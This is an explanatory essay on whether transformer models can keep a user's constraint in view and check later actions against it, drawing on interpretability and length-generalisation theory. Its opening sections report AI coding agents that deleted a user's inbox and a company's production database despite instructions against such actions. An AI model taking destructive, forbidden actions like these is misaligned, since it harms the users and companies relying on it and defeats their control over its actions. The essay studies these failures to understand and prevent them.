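# Can transformer language models track a stated constraint and check later actions against it?

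## What would it mean for a model to track a constraint and check an action against it?

A transformer language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which means that software executes the commands the model writes, so its output can edit a document, send an email or delete a file. People who give a model that much access usually also give it constraints. A constraint is a requirement or prohibition, stated in the context (the text the model receives as input), that limits what the model may later output or do.

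Suppose a user starts a session with a coding agent by writing "never delete a file without asking me". The agent then works for 20,000 tokens, about 15,000 words of code, test output and messages. An old folder now looks redundant, and the obvious next step is to delete the files in it. That deletion is the later action the constraint applies to, and the 20,000 tokens are the distance between the two. The questions are whether the agent has tracked the constraint if it stops and asks, and what went wrong if it deletes the files.

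Sometimes a model fails to follow an instruction because the instruction has dropped out of its input, so the model cannot track it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox (Fortune, 2026). According to Yue, whose explanation the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. In compaction, the agent's software condenses older parts of a session to save room. Such a failure is harder to explain when the instruction is still in the context, word for word, as the model writes the delete command.

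### How a later position reads an earlier one

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note in presenting a tool that teaches non-experts how these models work. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define it, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text; developers then usually train it further to converse and follow instructions. To write a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Each run has only the fixed weights and the text so far to draw on. So there is no separate notebook where the rule about deleting files could sit. (Real systems do store intermediate results to save time, but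 those results follow from the same text.)

During a run, each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers that the model's layers update in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. The stream does no processing itself. Layers write to it, and later layers read the result. The numbers inside the network at a given layer and position are called activations.

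Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At position i, a head computes a weight Aᵢⱼ for each position j up to and including i, and the weights sum to one. It then forms the weighted average

rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and V is a matrix, fixed in training, that selects what to copy. A second matrix converts rᵢ into a form the head can add to the stream at position i. The weight depends on how well a vector computed at position i (the query) matches one computed at position j (the key). Heads read from earlier positions and their own, never from later ones, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also sets out.

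In the file example, a head at the position where the delete command is about to appear can attend to the tokens of "never delete a file" in a single step, without passing through the 20,000 tokens in between. A recurrent network, an older design, would have to carry the rule forward through every one of those tokens. Attention only reaches backward, so the activations at the rule's positions cannot contain anything about the old folder, which came up later. Any comparison between rule and action therefore has to happen at the action or just before it, where the model can read both. The architecture allows this, but whether a trained model does it is an empirical question.

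### Encoded, recalled, causally used, checked

"The model remembers the rule" can mean at least four things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. Philosophers and neuroscientists have had the same problem with the word "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information a state carries from whether its format is usable and whether the system uses it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) similarly counts a state that carries information as a representation only if the system can exploit that information and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

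The weakest claim is that the model has *encoded* the constraint, meaning that some decoder can read information about it from the activations. This is nearly trivial at the rule's own positions, where the words of the rule are the input, but more interesting at the position just before the delete command. Even there, the model may encode the rule but fail to recall it. The activations may differ enough for a decoder to tell sessions with the rule from sessions without it, and the model may still misstate the rule when the user asks for it. Baker and colleagues give the retina as an example of information in an awkward format. Its signals carry the identity of the object in view, but the brain needs a lot of further processing to extract it.

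*Recall* means that the model can state the constraint correctly when asked. But the question itself provides a cue. "What did I say about deleting files?" contains the words that attention heads need to find the rule, while a half-finished clean-up of an old folder may not. Psychologists distinguish retrospective memory, which is answering a question about the past, from prospective memory, which is acting on an earlier intention at the right time without being asked. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models and illustrates it with the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who left a cello in the trunk of a taxi. He could presumably have said where it was if someone had asked. Similarly, an agent may state the rule perfectly when asked about it, yet still delete the folder if no one asks.

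*Causal use* means that changing the model's internal representation of the constraint changes the later action to match. Yetman points out that someone who can only use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk is not using its information about the streets. Similarly, if altering the representation of the rule merely turned the agent's output into nonsense, that would not show that the agent uses the rule's content. But if changing "never delete" to "delete freely" makes the agent go ahead, and changing it to "ask my colleague first" makes the agent write to the colleague, then the content of the representation is affecting the action.

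The strongest claim is that the model performs a *check*, meaning that an internal computation compares a candidate action with the constraint and the result affects the output. Causal use of the constraint does not require a check. The rule might make the agent more cautious in general, so that it also asks before renaming a file or running the tests. Or it might lower the probability of the word "delete" and of `rm`, the usual command for removing files. In both cases the rule affects what the agent does and the old folder is not deleted, but the model has not computed whether this particular step breaks the rule. For a check, the model's activations would have to represent that the step deletes files and that the user has not agreed to it, and the model would have to compare this with the rule and use the result to predict the next token.

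These claims do not form a strict ladder. A model might, for instance, act on a rule that it could not state.

### Two senses of "causal"

In causal use, the cause and effect are both inside the network and its output, where the representation of the rule causes the model to ask or prevents the deletion. The example also involves a causal relation in the file system, where running a command causes the loss of a file. A model may or may not represent that second relation. If it does, it represents the action *as* something that would cause a violation.

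A rule can influence an agent's behaviour even when the agent doesn't represent what a particular action will do, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose the rule is to ask before deleting files, and a script with the harmless name `refresh.sh` empties a folder on its third line. An agent strongly influenced by the rule, which asks before every `rm`, may run this script without asking because nothing in its activations connects the script with deletion. Another agent may accurately represent that a command will erase the folder and issue it anyway, because the rule has no influence at that step. A stronger reminder of the rule might help the second agent but would do little for the first, which doesn't represent that the script deletes files.

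To check an action against a constraint, a model needs to know more about the consequences of some actions than others. For `rm report.txt`, the command name is nearly enough. For a script whose text appeared earlier in the session, the model has to use that text as well as the rule. If the agent has never opened the script, the context doesn't show what the script does, and the only safe course is to read it or ask.

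The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart from outside, as a case from April 2026 shows. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of a software company, PocketOS, despite instructions against destructive commands. The agent had been working on a routine task in the staging environment, the company's test version of its system. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call to the cloud provider deleted both the database and the backups. A call that deletes a disposable test copy can look much like one that deletes customers' data, so telling them apart requires knowing what the call affects. The agent's later confession is evidence that it could recall the instructions once the damage was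 in its context, but doesn't show whether it checked the call against them beforehand.

### Why good behaviour does not settle it

The user cares about adherence, the share of cases in which the later action satisfies the constraint. But suppose the agent reaches the old folder and asks before deleting it. Developers may well have trained it to ask before deletions, and it might have asked even if the user had never mentioned files. If so, the session is no evidence that the model encoded the rule when it acted, let alone that it checked the action against it.

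The obvious remedy is to remove the constraint and see whether the behaviour changes. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) build their tests this way in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the unstated constraint is that the car has to be there. A model that recommends driving out of general caution also answers correctly, and only a matched question without the constraint reveals the difference. Zhang and colleagues use a similar control, in which the user has dealt with the risk before the occasion arises, to identify models that remind people of everything. For the deletion rule, the matched sessions would be one in which the user wrote "delete whatever you like" and one in which the user has since approved the removal of this folder.

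Matched sessions can show that the sentence influences the action, but not how. Early in the session, the agent may have written a plan to archive old files rather than delete them, and 20,000 tokens later it may be following that plan. The rule would then have influenced the action through the plan, and the agent need not have checked the action against the rule. Failures are also ambiguous. If the agent deletes a folder, the rule may have faded from the model's activations, the model may have misunderstood the script, or it may have judged the action a violation without that judgment affecting its output.

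### What evidence each claim needs

The standard tool for testing encoding is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limits. Researchers would collect many long sessions, half with the deletion rule and half with a neutral sentence in its place, and record the residual stream just before the delete command. They would then train the probe on some sessions and test it on others. A probe trained to predict whether the step would break the rule supports a stronger conclusion than one trained to predict whether there is a rule about deletion.

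Recovering a constraint from a model's activations with a probe does not show that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated that a probe can recover a property even when the model cannot use it for its task. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) accordingly treats extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use. A failed probe does not rule out use, however, because a different probe might recover the property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies image models that count objects, reports activations that influenced the answer even though a probe could read the count from them only weakly.

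A direct question is enough to test whether a model recalls a constraint. Zhang and colleagues append the question to the same dialogue that precedes the action, so that both tests use the same context. The question has to go in a separate copy of the session, because asking it in the original would remind the model of the constraint. If the model answers correctly but takes the wrong action, it still had the constraint but failed to apply it.

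To test whether a model's activations cause it to follow a constraint, a researcher has to change them. In activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe step by step in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on one input, saves its activations, and copies selected ones into a run on a closely similar input. The two inputs could be the same session with "never delete a file without asking me" in one and "always delete files without asking me" in the other. Copying activations from the prohibiting session into the permissive one tests whether they are sufficient to make the model ask before deleting. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the replaced activations were necessary for it to ask. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results.

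Steering is a cruder intervention in which the researcher adds a chosen vector to the model's activations while it generates text. The vector might be the average difference between activations in sessions with the rule and sessions without it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) considers this a stronger causal test than a probe's readout, because a direction can be readable and still have no connection to the output. But *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work in which steering pushes activations into states that no prompt would produce. A vector that makes the agent ask more often may therefore be unrelated to how the user's sentence normally affects the agent.

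Showing that a model checks an action against a rule takes a further experiment, one that intervenes on the result of the comparison. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Interpretability at Scale* on Alpaca, a small instruction-following model. Alpaca had to answer yes only if a price lay between two stated amounts. They hypothesised that it computes true-or-false values, such as whether the price exceeds the lower limit. To test this, they looked for the part of the activations that holds such a value and swapped that part between prompts to see whether the answer changed as predicted. For the deletion rule, researchers would look for the activations that hold the verdict "this step breaks the rule" in a session where the agent is about to delete the folder, then insert them into a session where it is about to rename a file. If the agent relies on that verdict,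 it should stop and ask about the rename. The reverse swap should make it go ahead with the deletion, even though it still represents both the rule and the command.

A further test comes from a circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda use as a teaching example, in which component C is active only if A and B both are. Here, A represents the rule, B the fact that this step deletes a file, and C the verdict. In a session with no rule and a harmless rename, inserting A or B alone changes nothing, but inserting C makes the agent ask. In a session with the rule and a real deletion, removing any of the three stops the agent from asking. If the rule only made the agent more cautious, inserting A alone would make it ask about the rename too.

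## Can the architecture do this at any length, in principle?

In a transformer, an attention head at the delete command can reach the user's rule in one step at any distance, and later text can't alter the activations at the rule's positions. Retrieval can still fail if the head gives the rule too little weight among thousands of competing tokens. The computation that follows can also fail if the model reads all the relevant messages but works out the wrong status from them. Theorists have found problems with both retrieval and computation, and the problems with computation depend as much on the kind of constraint as on the length of the session.

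### Attention thins out as the context grows

A head first gives every earlier token a score, the logit, for how well its key matches the query. A function named softmax then turns the logits into weights:

Aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where zⱼ is the logit of token j. An exponential is never zero, so every token takes some share of the weight, however irrelevant it is. In a short context the shares of irrelevant tokens hardly matter, but in a long one they add up.

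Suppose one token of the rule has a logit 8 higher than n other tokens, all of which match equally badly. Its weight is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + n)

and e⁸ is about 2,981. With 1,000 competitors the rule token gets about 0.75 of the head's attention. With 10,000 it gets 0.23, and with 100,000 only 0.03. To keep a weight of one half, its advantage would have to equal ln n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 competitors and 11.5 for 100,000. Distance as such doesn't enter into this. A rule stated right before the delete command, at the end of a 100,000-token session, would face the same crowd, unless the head also favours recent tokens.

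The logarithm grows slowly, so a model could keep up for a long time by learning a larger advantage. But it can't keep up forever, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved. If all of a head's logits lie between m and M, the weight of any one token among n obeys

(1/n) · e^(−(M−m)/θ) ≤ Aₖ ≤ (1/n) · e^((M−m)/θ)

where θ is the temperature, a setting that makes the weights sharper when it is low (the formula above has θ = 1). Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n, so every weight goes to zero as the context grows. This is attention dispersion. The rest of the proof establishes that a transformer's logits really do have such bounds, and that the bounds don't depend on length. The vocabulary is finite, the feedforward layers are continuous functions, and an attention head only averages what it reads. None of these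 steps can push the vectors outside a fixed region, however long the text.

The length at which this matters depends on M − m, the spread between a head's largest and smallest logits. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two small open models from Google, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average was 5.7 in one and 5.8 in the other. With a spread of 5.7, a token with the highest logit would get at most 7% of the attention weight at that length, even if every other token had the lowest. But the widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.8, and a head with that spread could in principle put 96% of its weight on one token out of 100,000. So the lemma doesn't prevent the sharpest heads from focusing on one token at the lengths people use today, but those heads may not be the ones that read constraints.

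Dispersion does the most harm when a model's inputs are far longer than those it was trained on. Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever the attention looked too diffuse raised accuracy with 16,384 items only to 14.0%.

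A rule can still have an effect when its attention weight is small. A rule usually has several informative tokens, and eight of them with an advantage of 8 each would together hold 0.19 of the weight against 100,000 competitors, compared with 0.03 for one such token. The contributions of unrelated tokens may also partly cancel out, and later layers can amplify what is left.

The lemma also applies only to softmax, and designers can replace it. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use a function, α-entmax, that sets every weight below a threshold to exactly zero, so that a thousand more irrelevant tokens need not take anything from the rule. Another remedy is to multiply the logits by a factor that grows with the length, say s · ln n. An advantage of a then becomes s · a · ln n, and the weight of the rule token becomes

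n^(sa) / (n^(sa) + n)

which stays above one half at every length once sa is greater than 1.

Vasylenko and colleagues compared these options in models with 420 million parameters, trained on contexts of 2,048 tokens. The models had to find a single planted item in 16,000 tokens of filler. Ordinary softmax succeeded 0.8% of the time, sparse attention alone 1.2%, scaled softmax 75.2%, and sparse attention with learned scaling 97.4%. Sparse attention therefore helped little here without scaling. On a harder version of the task at 8,000 tokens, the best method succeeded only 25.4% of the time. Still, dispersion looks like a consequence of one design choice rather than a limit on attention in general. Veličković and colleagues themselves list sparse, local and unnormalised attention as ways to avoid it, but note that none had matched the standard design's success at scale.

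### Many routes from the rule to the action

The direct step from rule to command isn't the only route. A head halfway through the session may read the rule while the model is writing a plan, and the head at the delete command may then read the plan. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, took all such routes into account. They asked how much the final vector at the last position, yₙ, can change when the starting vector of an earlier token, vᵢ, changes a little. Their bound is

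‖∂yₙ/∂vᵢ‖ ≤ C · Σ ᾱ(k₁, i) · ᾱ(k₂, k₁) · … · ᾱ(n, k_L)

where the sum runs over all routes i ≤ k₁ ≤ k₂ ≤ … ≤ n, one hop per layer. Each ᾱ is the attention weight of a hop, rescaled, plus 1 if the hop stays at the same position (that is the residual stream carrying the vector upwards). C is a constant. In words, a token's possible influence is the sum over all routes to the end, and each route counts for the product of the weights along it.

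Early tokens have far more routes to the last position than later ones. In a model with two layers, a token 20,000 positions back has 20,001 routes, and with three layers it has about 200 million. The last token has only one. Everything the model needs for its next token has to fit through one final vector, and Barbero and colleagues call the resulting loss of information over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks. The bound sets a higher limit on the influence of a rule at the top of a session than on that of a correction made in the middle. It is also consistent with an experiment they ran on Gemini 1.5, a Google model. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, the model was already answering "one" at 300 digits. It did considerably better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit.

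The bound is an upper limit, though, so a token with many routes may still have almost no influence if the weights along them are tiny. The derivation also treats the attention weights as independent of the input and replaces the normalisation steps with constants. We therefore have to measure how much of a prompt's influence survives in a trained model.

### When a check reduces to counting

Even if the rule reaches the position before the command, the model still has to work out whether the action would break it. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a theory of that step. Verifying a plan means deciding, given a starting situation, a list of actions and a goal, whether each action was allowed when it occurred and whether the plan reaches the goal. Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and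 effects, which are facts it makes true or false. A precondition is a constraint on a later action, stated in a form that can be analyzed mathematically.

One example is a robot that carries balls between rooms. To pick up a ball, the robot must be in the same room as the ball and have a free gripper and a charged battery. Picking up a heavy ball or dropping any ball drains the battery, and moving to another room recharges it. So "pick up ball B1" may be legal at step 3 and illegal at step 7, and the verifier has to track what happened in between.

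The coding agent fits the same scheme. The precondition for deletion is the user's permission, which the user's messages can grant or revoke. At each deletion, the verifier must determine whether permission is in force.

Sarrof and colleagues analyse this with C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program can count how many earlier positions have some property, add, subtract and compare such counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". A transformer can compare counts because an attention head that spreads its weight evenly over the context computes the share of tokens with a given property, and comparing two shares of the same text is equivalent to comparing two counts. In a theorem published in 2025, Huang and colleagues showed that if a C-RASP program solves a task, transformers trained in a certain idealised way achieve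 length generalisation on it, meaning that they succeed on longer inputs than they saw in training. In experiments, transformers have tended to fail at longer lengths on tasks that no C-RASP program solves.

Whether a C-RASP program can verify plans depends on what the actions may do to the facts:

- In *delete-free* domains, actions can make facts true but never false. (The name refers to deleting facts, not files.) Here the user can grant permission but never take it back. The program checks whether permission held at the start or whether the number of grants is above zero.
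- In *well-formed* domains, every effect of an action really changes something. The user can grant permission only when it is absent and revoke it only when it is present, so the two strictly alternate. The program takes the grants, subtracts the revocations, and adds one if permission held at the start. The result is always 1 or 0, and 1 means permitted.
- In general *STRIPS* domains, named after a standard planning formalism, an action may have no effect because the fact already holds. The user can now grant a permission that is already in force, and subtraction no longer works.
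- With *conditional effects*, what an action does depends on the current state. Imagine a button that turns permission on if it is off and off if it is on. The verifier then has to know whether the number of presses is odd or even, and no C-RASP program can compute that for every length.

The failure in the STRIPS case takes only three messages, starting without permission:

| Messages so far | Grants minus revocations | Is deletion permitted? |
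|---|---|---|
| grant | 1 | yes |
| grant, grant | 2 | yes |
| grant, grant, revoke | 1 | no |

In the last row the count still points to "permitted", and it is wrong. The second grant changed nothing but raised the count, so a single revocation no longer brings it back to zero. The verifier has to find the last message that mattered and ignore the totals. Sarrof and colleagues prove that some STRIPS domains require this and that no C-RASP program can do it at every length. (The theorem asserts that such domains exist, not that all STRIPS domains are like this.)

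Real conversations are rarely well-formed, because people repeat themselves. A user might write "yes, go ahead" five times over an afternoon and "stop deleting things" once. A model that relied on counting would carry on deleting. After ten reminders of a prohibition and one message lifting it, the same model would keep refusing for too long, which is annoying but safer. The rule in the running example is easier to track than either case, because the user states it once and never withdraws it. The model only has to detect the rule and whether the user has approved this particular folder.

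That last part raises a separate difficulty, because a long session involves files whose names never came up in training. To cover this, Sarrof and colleagues extended the language to C\*-RASP, which adds one operation that tests whether two places in the text refer to the same object, regardless of which object it is. A program can then match `delete report.txt` with an earlier approval of `report.txt`. The verdicts for the four kinds of domain stay the same.

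They then trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. In one domain, actions add coloured balls to bags or remove them. Models generalised well when the rules forbade redundant actions but got worse with length when the rules allowed them. Another domain was the puzzle game Lights Out, where pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours. When a press was a single action with conditional effects, the models did no better than guessing, even though the set of lights never changed. They then rewrote the game in well-formed terms, with a separate action for each combination of lights that a press could meet, so pressing a corner light became eight different actions. The models generalised perfectly on this version, in which each action specified the state it applied to.

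### The flip-flop problem

Finding the most recent of several conflicting messages is the same problem as reading a flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit until something overwrites it. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) turned this problem into a test for language models in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. The text is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit, as in "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0". The instruction w writes the next bit to memory, i marks the next bit as irrelevant, and r reads the bit in memory. After every r, the model has to produce the bit that followed the latest w.

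Ordinary work constraints often have this form, such as "commit only if the tests have passed since your last edit". Each edit writes "untested", each successful test run writes "tested", and the commit reads the most recent value. Counting edits and test runs gives the wrong answer, because agents often make several edits in a row and may run the tests twice.

A two-layer transformer with suitable weights can solve the flip-flop task, so the architecture has the capacity. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in different configurations to see what solutions training would find. The training sequences had 512 symbols, and 80% of the instructions were ignore (i) instructions. The models could look perfect on new sequences of the same kind, but they made sporadic, unpredictable errors when the share of ignore instructions was 98% or only 10%. Liu and colleagues called these errors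 attention glitches. Distance alone can't explain the errors in the 10% case, because the latest write is usually only a few symbols back.

Penalising diffuse attention during training cut the errors by about a factor of ten but never removed them, and it sometimes produced attention heads that attended firmly to the wrong write. Adding the rare kinds of sequence to the training data worked much better, and the researchers found no errors in 6 of 25 such runs. The LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, made no errors in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training data. It carries its memory forward token by token, which is a handicap when the text is rich but suits a task with only one bit to remember.

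In 2023, Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the link between such glitches and the mistakes of large language models was a conjecture. The theory has since become much more precise. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which regular languages C-RASP can express. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can recognise, and many workflow rules, including the one about tests and commits, are of this type. There is now a procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can express a given rule of this type. Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow 125 regular languages on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages that C-RASP can express,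 but fell quickly for the others. These results came from the best runs of each configuration, with position information removed, so the setting was cleaner than any real model's.

Large pretrained models fit the theory less closely. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models could give the token next to the first or the last occurrence of a repeated symbol. Finding the last occurrence is the flip-flop task again, while finding the first is within C-RASP. The models did badly at both on strings of at most 50 tokens. Yet at those lengths they almost perfectly copied strings with repeated symbols, a task that is hard according to the theory. They did make copying errors on passages of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin, mostly after tokens that had several different continuations in the text. Pretraining evidently determines which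 abilities are strong at short lengths, but Veitsman and colleagues conclude that it does not remove the underlying limits on length generalisation.

### How far the theorems reach

None of these results settles what a particular model does at 20,000 tokens. The positive theorems assume a learner that considers only transformers of a restricted form and picks the simplest one that is right on *every* input up to a certain length. They guarantee that once this training length is large enough, the chosen model will also be right on inputs twice as long, but they don't specify how large is enough. No company trains models this way. The negative theorems imply that failures must keep occurring as lengths grow without limit, which is compatible with flawless behaviour at every length a user will ever try. A model trained on contexts of 200,000 tokens isn't generalising to a new length at 20,000,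 so it may have learned something that works well enough within that range.

The theory of plan verification is about judging a finished plan, whereas an agent must check each step before taking it. Sarrof and colleagues caution that their results don't carry over directly to producing plans. Their guarantees cover models that use absolute position encodings or none, but not the rotary encodings that other models use.

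I think the theory is mainly useful for predicting which constraints are fragile. A prohibition that nobody lifts should be easier to follow at new lengths than a permission that the user grants, repeats and then withdraws.

### What written steps add

Everything so far concerns a model that goes straight from the context to the action. Each token position passes through the same fixed number of layers, and that limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it has to produce a token. Suppose the user protects one file, and the agent then renames it again and again. To know whether the file it is about to delete is the protected one, the model has to follow the chain of names. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, proved that a chain of n such changes takes at least

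log₂(n + 1)

layers, rounded up, if a single layer can only connect states that are directly linked. Each further layer doubles the reach. Fifteen renames need four layers, and a thousand need ten. In their toy experiment with chains of up to 15 links, models with one layer reached 50% accuracy, models with three layers 91%, and it took four or five layers to solve the task. Large models have dozens of layers, so renaming alone is unlikely to exhaust them.

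Some problems demand more, such as tracking the order of five objects through a long series of reshuffles. Theorists believe this problem lies outside TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with gates that count. Transformers without written steps can't solve problems outside that class. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, removes this limit because the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back through attention, and gets a full pass through its layers for every token. Earlier work proved that, with enough written steps, some transformer can carry out any computation a computer can.

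"Some transformer can" is again a statement about capacity. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that the model learn its reasoning from short examples and extend it to longer ones. Under the idealised theory, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, chain of thought then stays within TC⁰. The paper identifies two obstacles, which are copying text that contains repetitions and finding the last occurrence of something. The second is the flip-flop problem again. For example, an agent that writes "deletion: permitted" or "deletion: not permitted" after every message must still find the latest of those notes when it reaches the delete command.

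Their solution changes what the model writes. First, every item that the model has to keep track of gets its own unique label, a signpost, so that the model can find it by matching. Second, the model records only changes, with the old value and the new one. After "grant, grant, revoke", the log would read:

- deletion: not permitted → permitted
- deletion: permitted → not permitted

The second grant leaves no entry, because it changed nothing. Entries in the two directions now strictly alternate, so subtracting one count from the other gives the right status, which puts the problem back in the class that counting can solve. Counting also lets the model keep the log up to date, since it can work out the current value from the existing entries when the next message arrives. Kraus and colleagues prove that with unlimited signposts, this scheme lets transformers learn to simulate any Turing machine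 at any length, again under idealised training. The number of tokens written grows only in proportion to the number of steps in the computation. A real model has a finite context window, so it would need only finitely many signposts. In their tests, both the log and the signposts helped small models and existing large ones.

A permission log is about the simplest case of such a scheme, with one item and two possible values. Kraus and colleagues concede that for most real problems it is much less obvious what the items are and what counts as a change. The log also helps only if the model recognises when a message grants or revokes permission, and a message such as "fine, but leave the photos alone" partly does both.

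## Does next-token training teach a model to prepare for a later action?

A transformer may be capable of following a constraint but never have learned to. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and critics have long suspected that such a model can only choose each token as it comes, without preparing for later ones. This may not matter much for the deletion rule, because the model only has to look back at the rule when the delete command comes up. Other constraints require preparation. A line of verse that has to rhyme needs words that lead up to the rhyme, and a line of limited width needs a break before the word that won't fit. An agent's early choice between archiving old files and deleting them also partly determines whether it will run into the deletion rule later.

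### Two objections to next-token prediction

The familiar objection is that errors compound. A model consumes its own output, so a wrong token becomes part of the input for everything after it. If each token is wrong with probability ε, the probability that L tokens are all correct is

(1 − ε)^L

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have made this argument.

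The formula assumes that there is exactly one correct answer and that the model can't recover from a mistake. If both were true, an agent would almost never complete 20,000 tokens of work, but coding agents often do, because they notice failed tests and fix them. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a model that predicts the next token correctly 99% of the time when the text so far is correct, as the formula assumes, has learned the task and only fails to carry it out. Software that detects errors and backtracks could still get the right answer from it.

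Their own objection is to teacher forcing, the training method in which a model predicts each token from the correct text before it rather than from its own output. This is efficient because the model can learn from every position in a text at once. But the correct text may contain hints that the model won't have when it has to produce the answer alone. If those hints make the prediction easy, the model may never learn how to work out the answer, and then backtracking can't help.

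Neither objection rules out planning by next-token predictors in principle. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a perfect next-token predictor would reproduce whatever planning went into the text. The dispute is about whether training produces anything like that predictor.

### A simple task that defeats teacher forcing

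Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task to test this. The model receives a map in which several separate paths lead away from a central node, and it has to write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one of them. A small version with two paths might look like this:

- Links, in random order: 3→12, 9→4, 7→9, 12→8, 7→3, 4→15
- Start: 7. Goal: 15
- Correct answer: 7, 9, 4, 15

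Only the step after 7 requires a decision, because 7 leads to both 9 and 3. The easy way to decide is to work backwards from the goal: 15 comes from 4, 4 comes from 9, and 9 comes from 7.

In training, however, the model has to predict the 4 when its input already includes "7, 9". It can find the link that starts with 9 and copy the other end, without using the goal. The same trick works for all the later nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the trick, training on the later nodes doesn't help it learn to work backwards.

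The trick fails only for the 9, so the model has to discover the whole backward search from feedback on that single token. If one step of the search is wrong, the result is no better than a guess, so training doesn't reward the model for getting most of the procedure right. If a model could try ten operations at each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would work, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the path. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduces this failure and describes how the model memorises the first step of each training example instead of learning the search.

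Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 maps, most of them until they got every training example right. On new maps of the same size and shape, the models' accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of paths, or 50% with two paths and 20% with five. A model that picked a path at random and then followed it perfectly would get the same score. When the researchers started the answer with a random neighbour of the start node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Mamba, which isn't a transformer, failed in the same way.

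The models had the capacity for the task. Even models trained from scratch solved it when the researchers had them write the path backwards from the goal, which made every step a simple lookup.

### Changing what the model has to predict

To keep models from copying from the correct answer, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced it in the input with dummy tokens, so the models had to predict the whole path from the map. On most maps, this was so hard that the models couldn't fit even the training data. On some easier maps, they learned the task and found the correct first step. In one case the researchers tracked, the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

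*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) kept next-token prediction almost unchanged and altered the training data. In some examples, a piece of the later path was inserted right after the start node, between special markers, so the model had to predict a node from the middle of the path before it had seen the nodes leading there. On maps with 2, 5 and 20 paths of length 5, ordinary training gave accuracies of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, and training with the inserted pieces gave 1.00 on all three. With two paths of length 10, the model still guessed when it answered directly, but it reached 0.91 when it wrote its own sub-goal before the path. Direct answers also failed with the permission log, and writing out an intermediate result helped there too.

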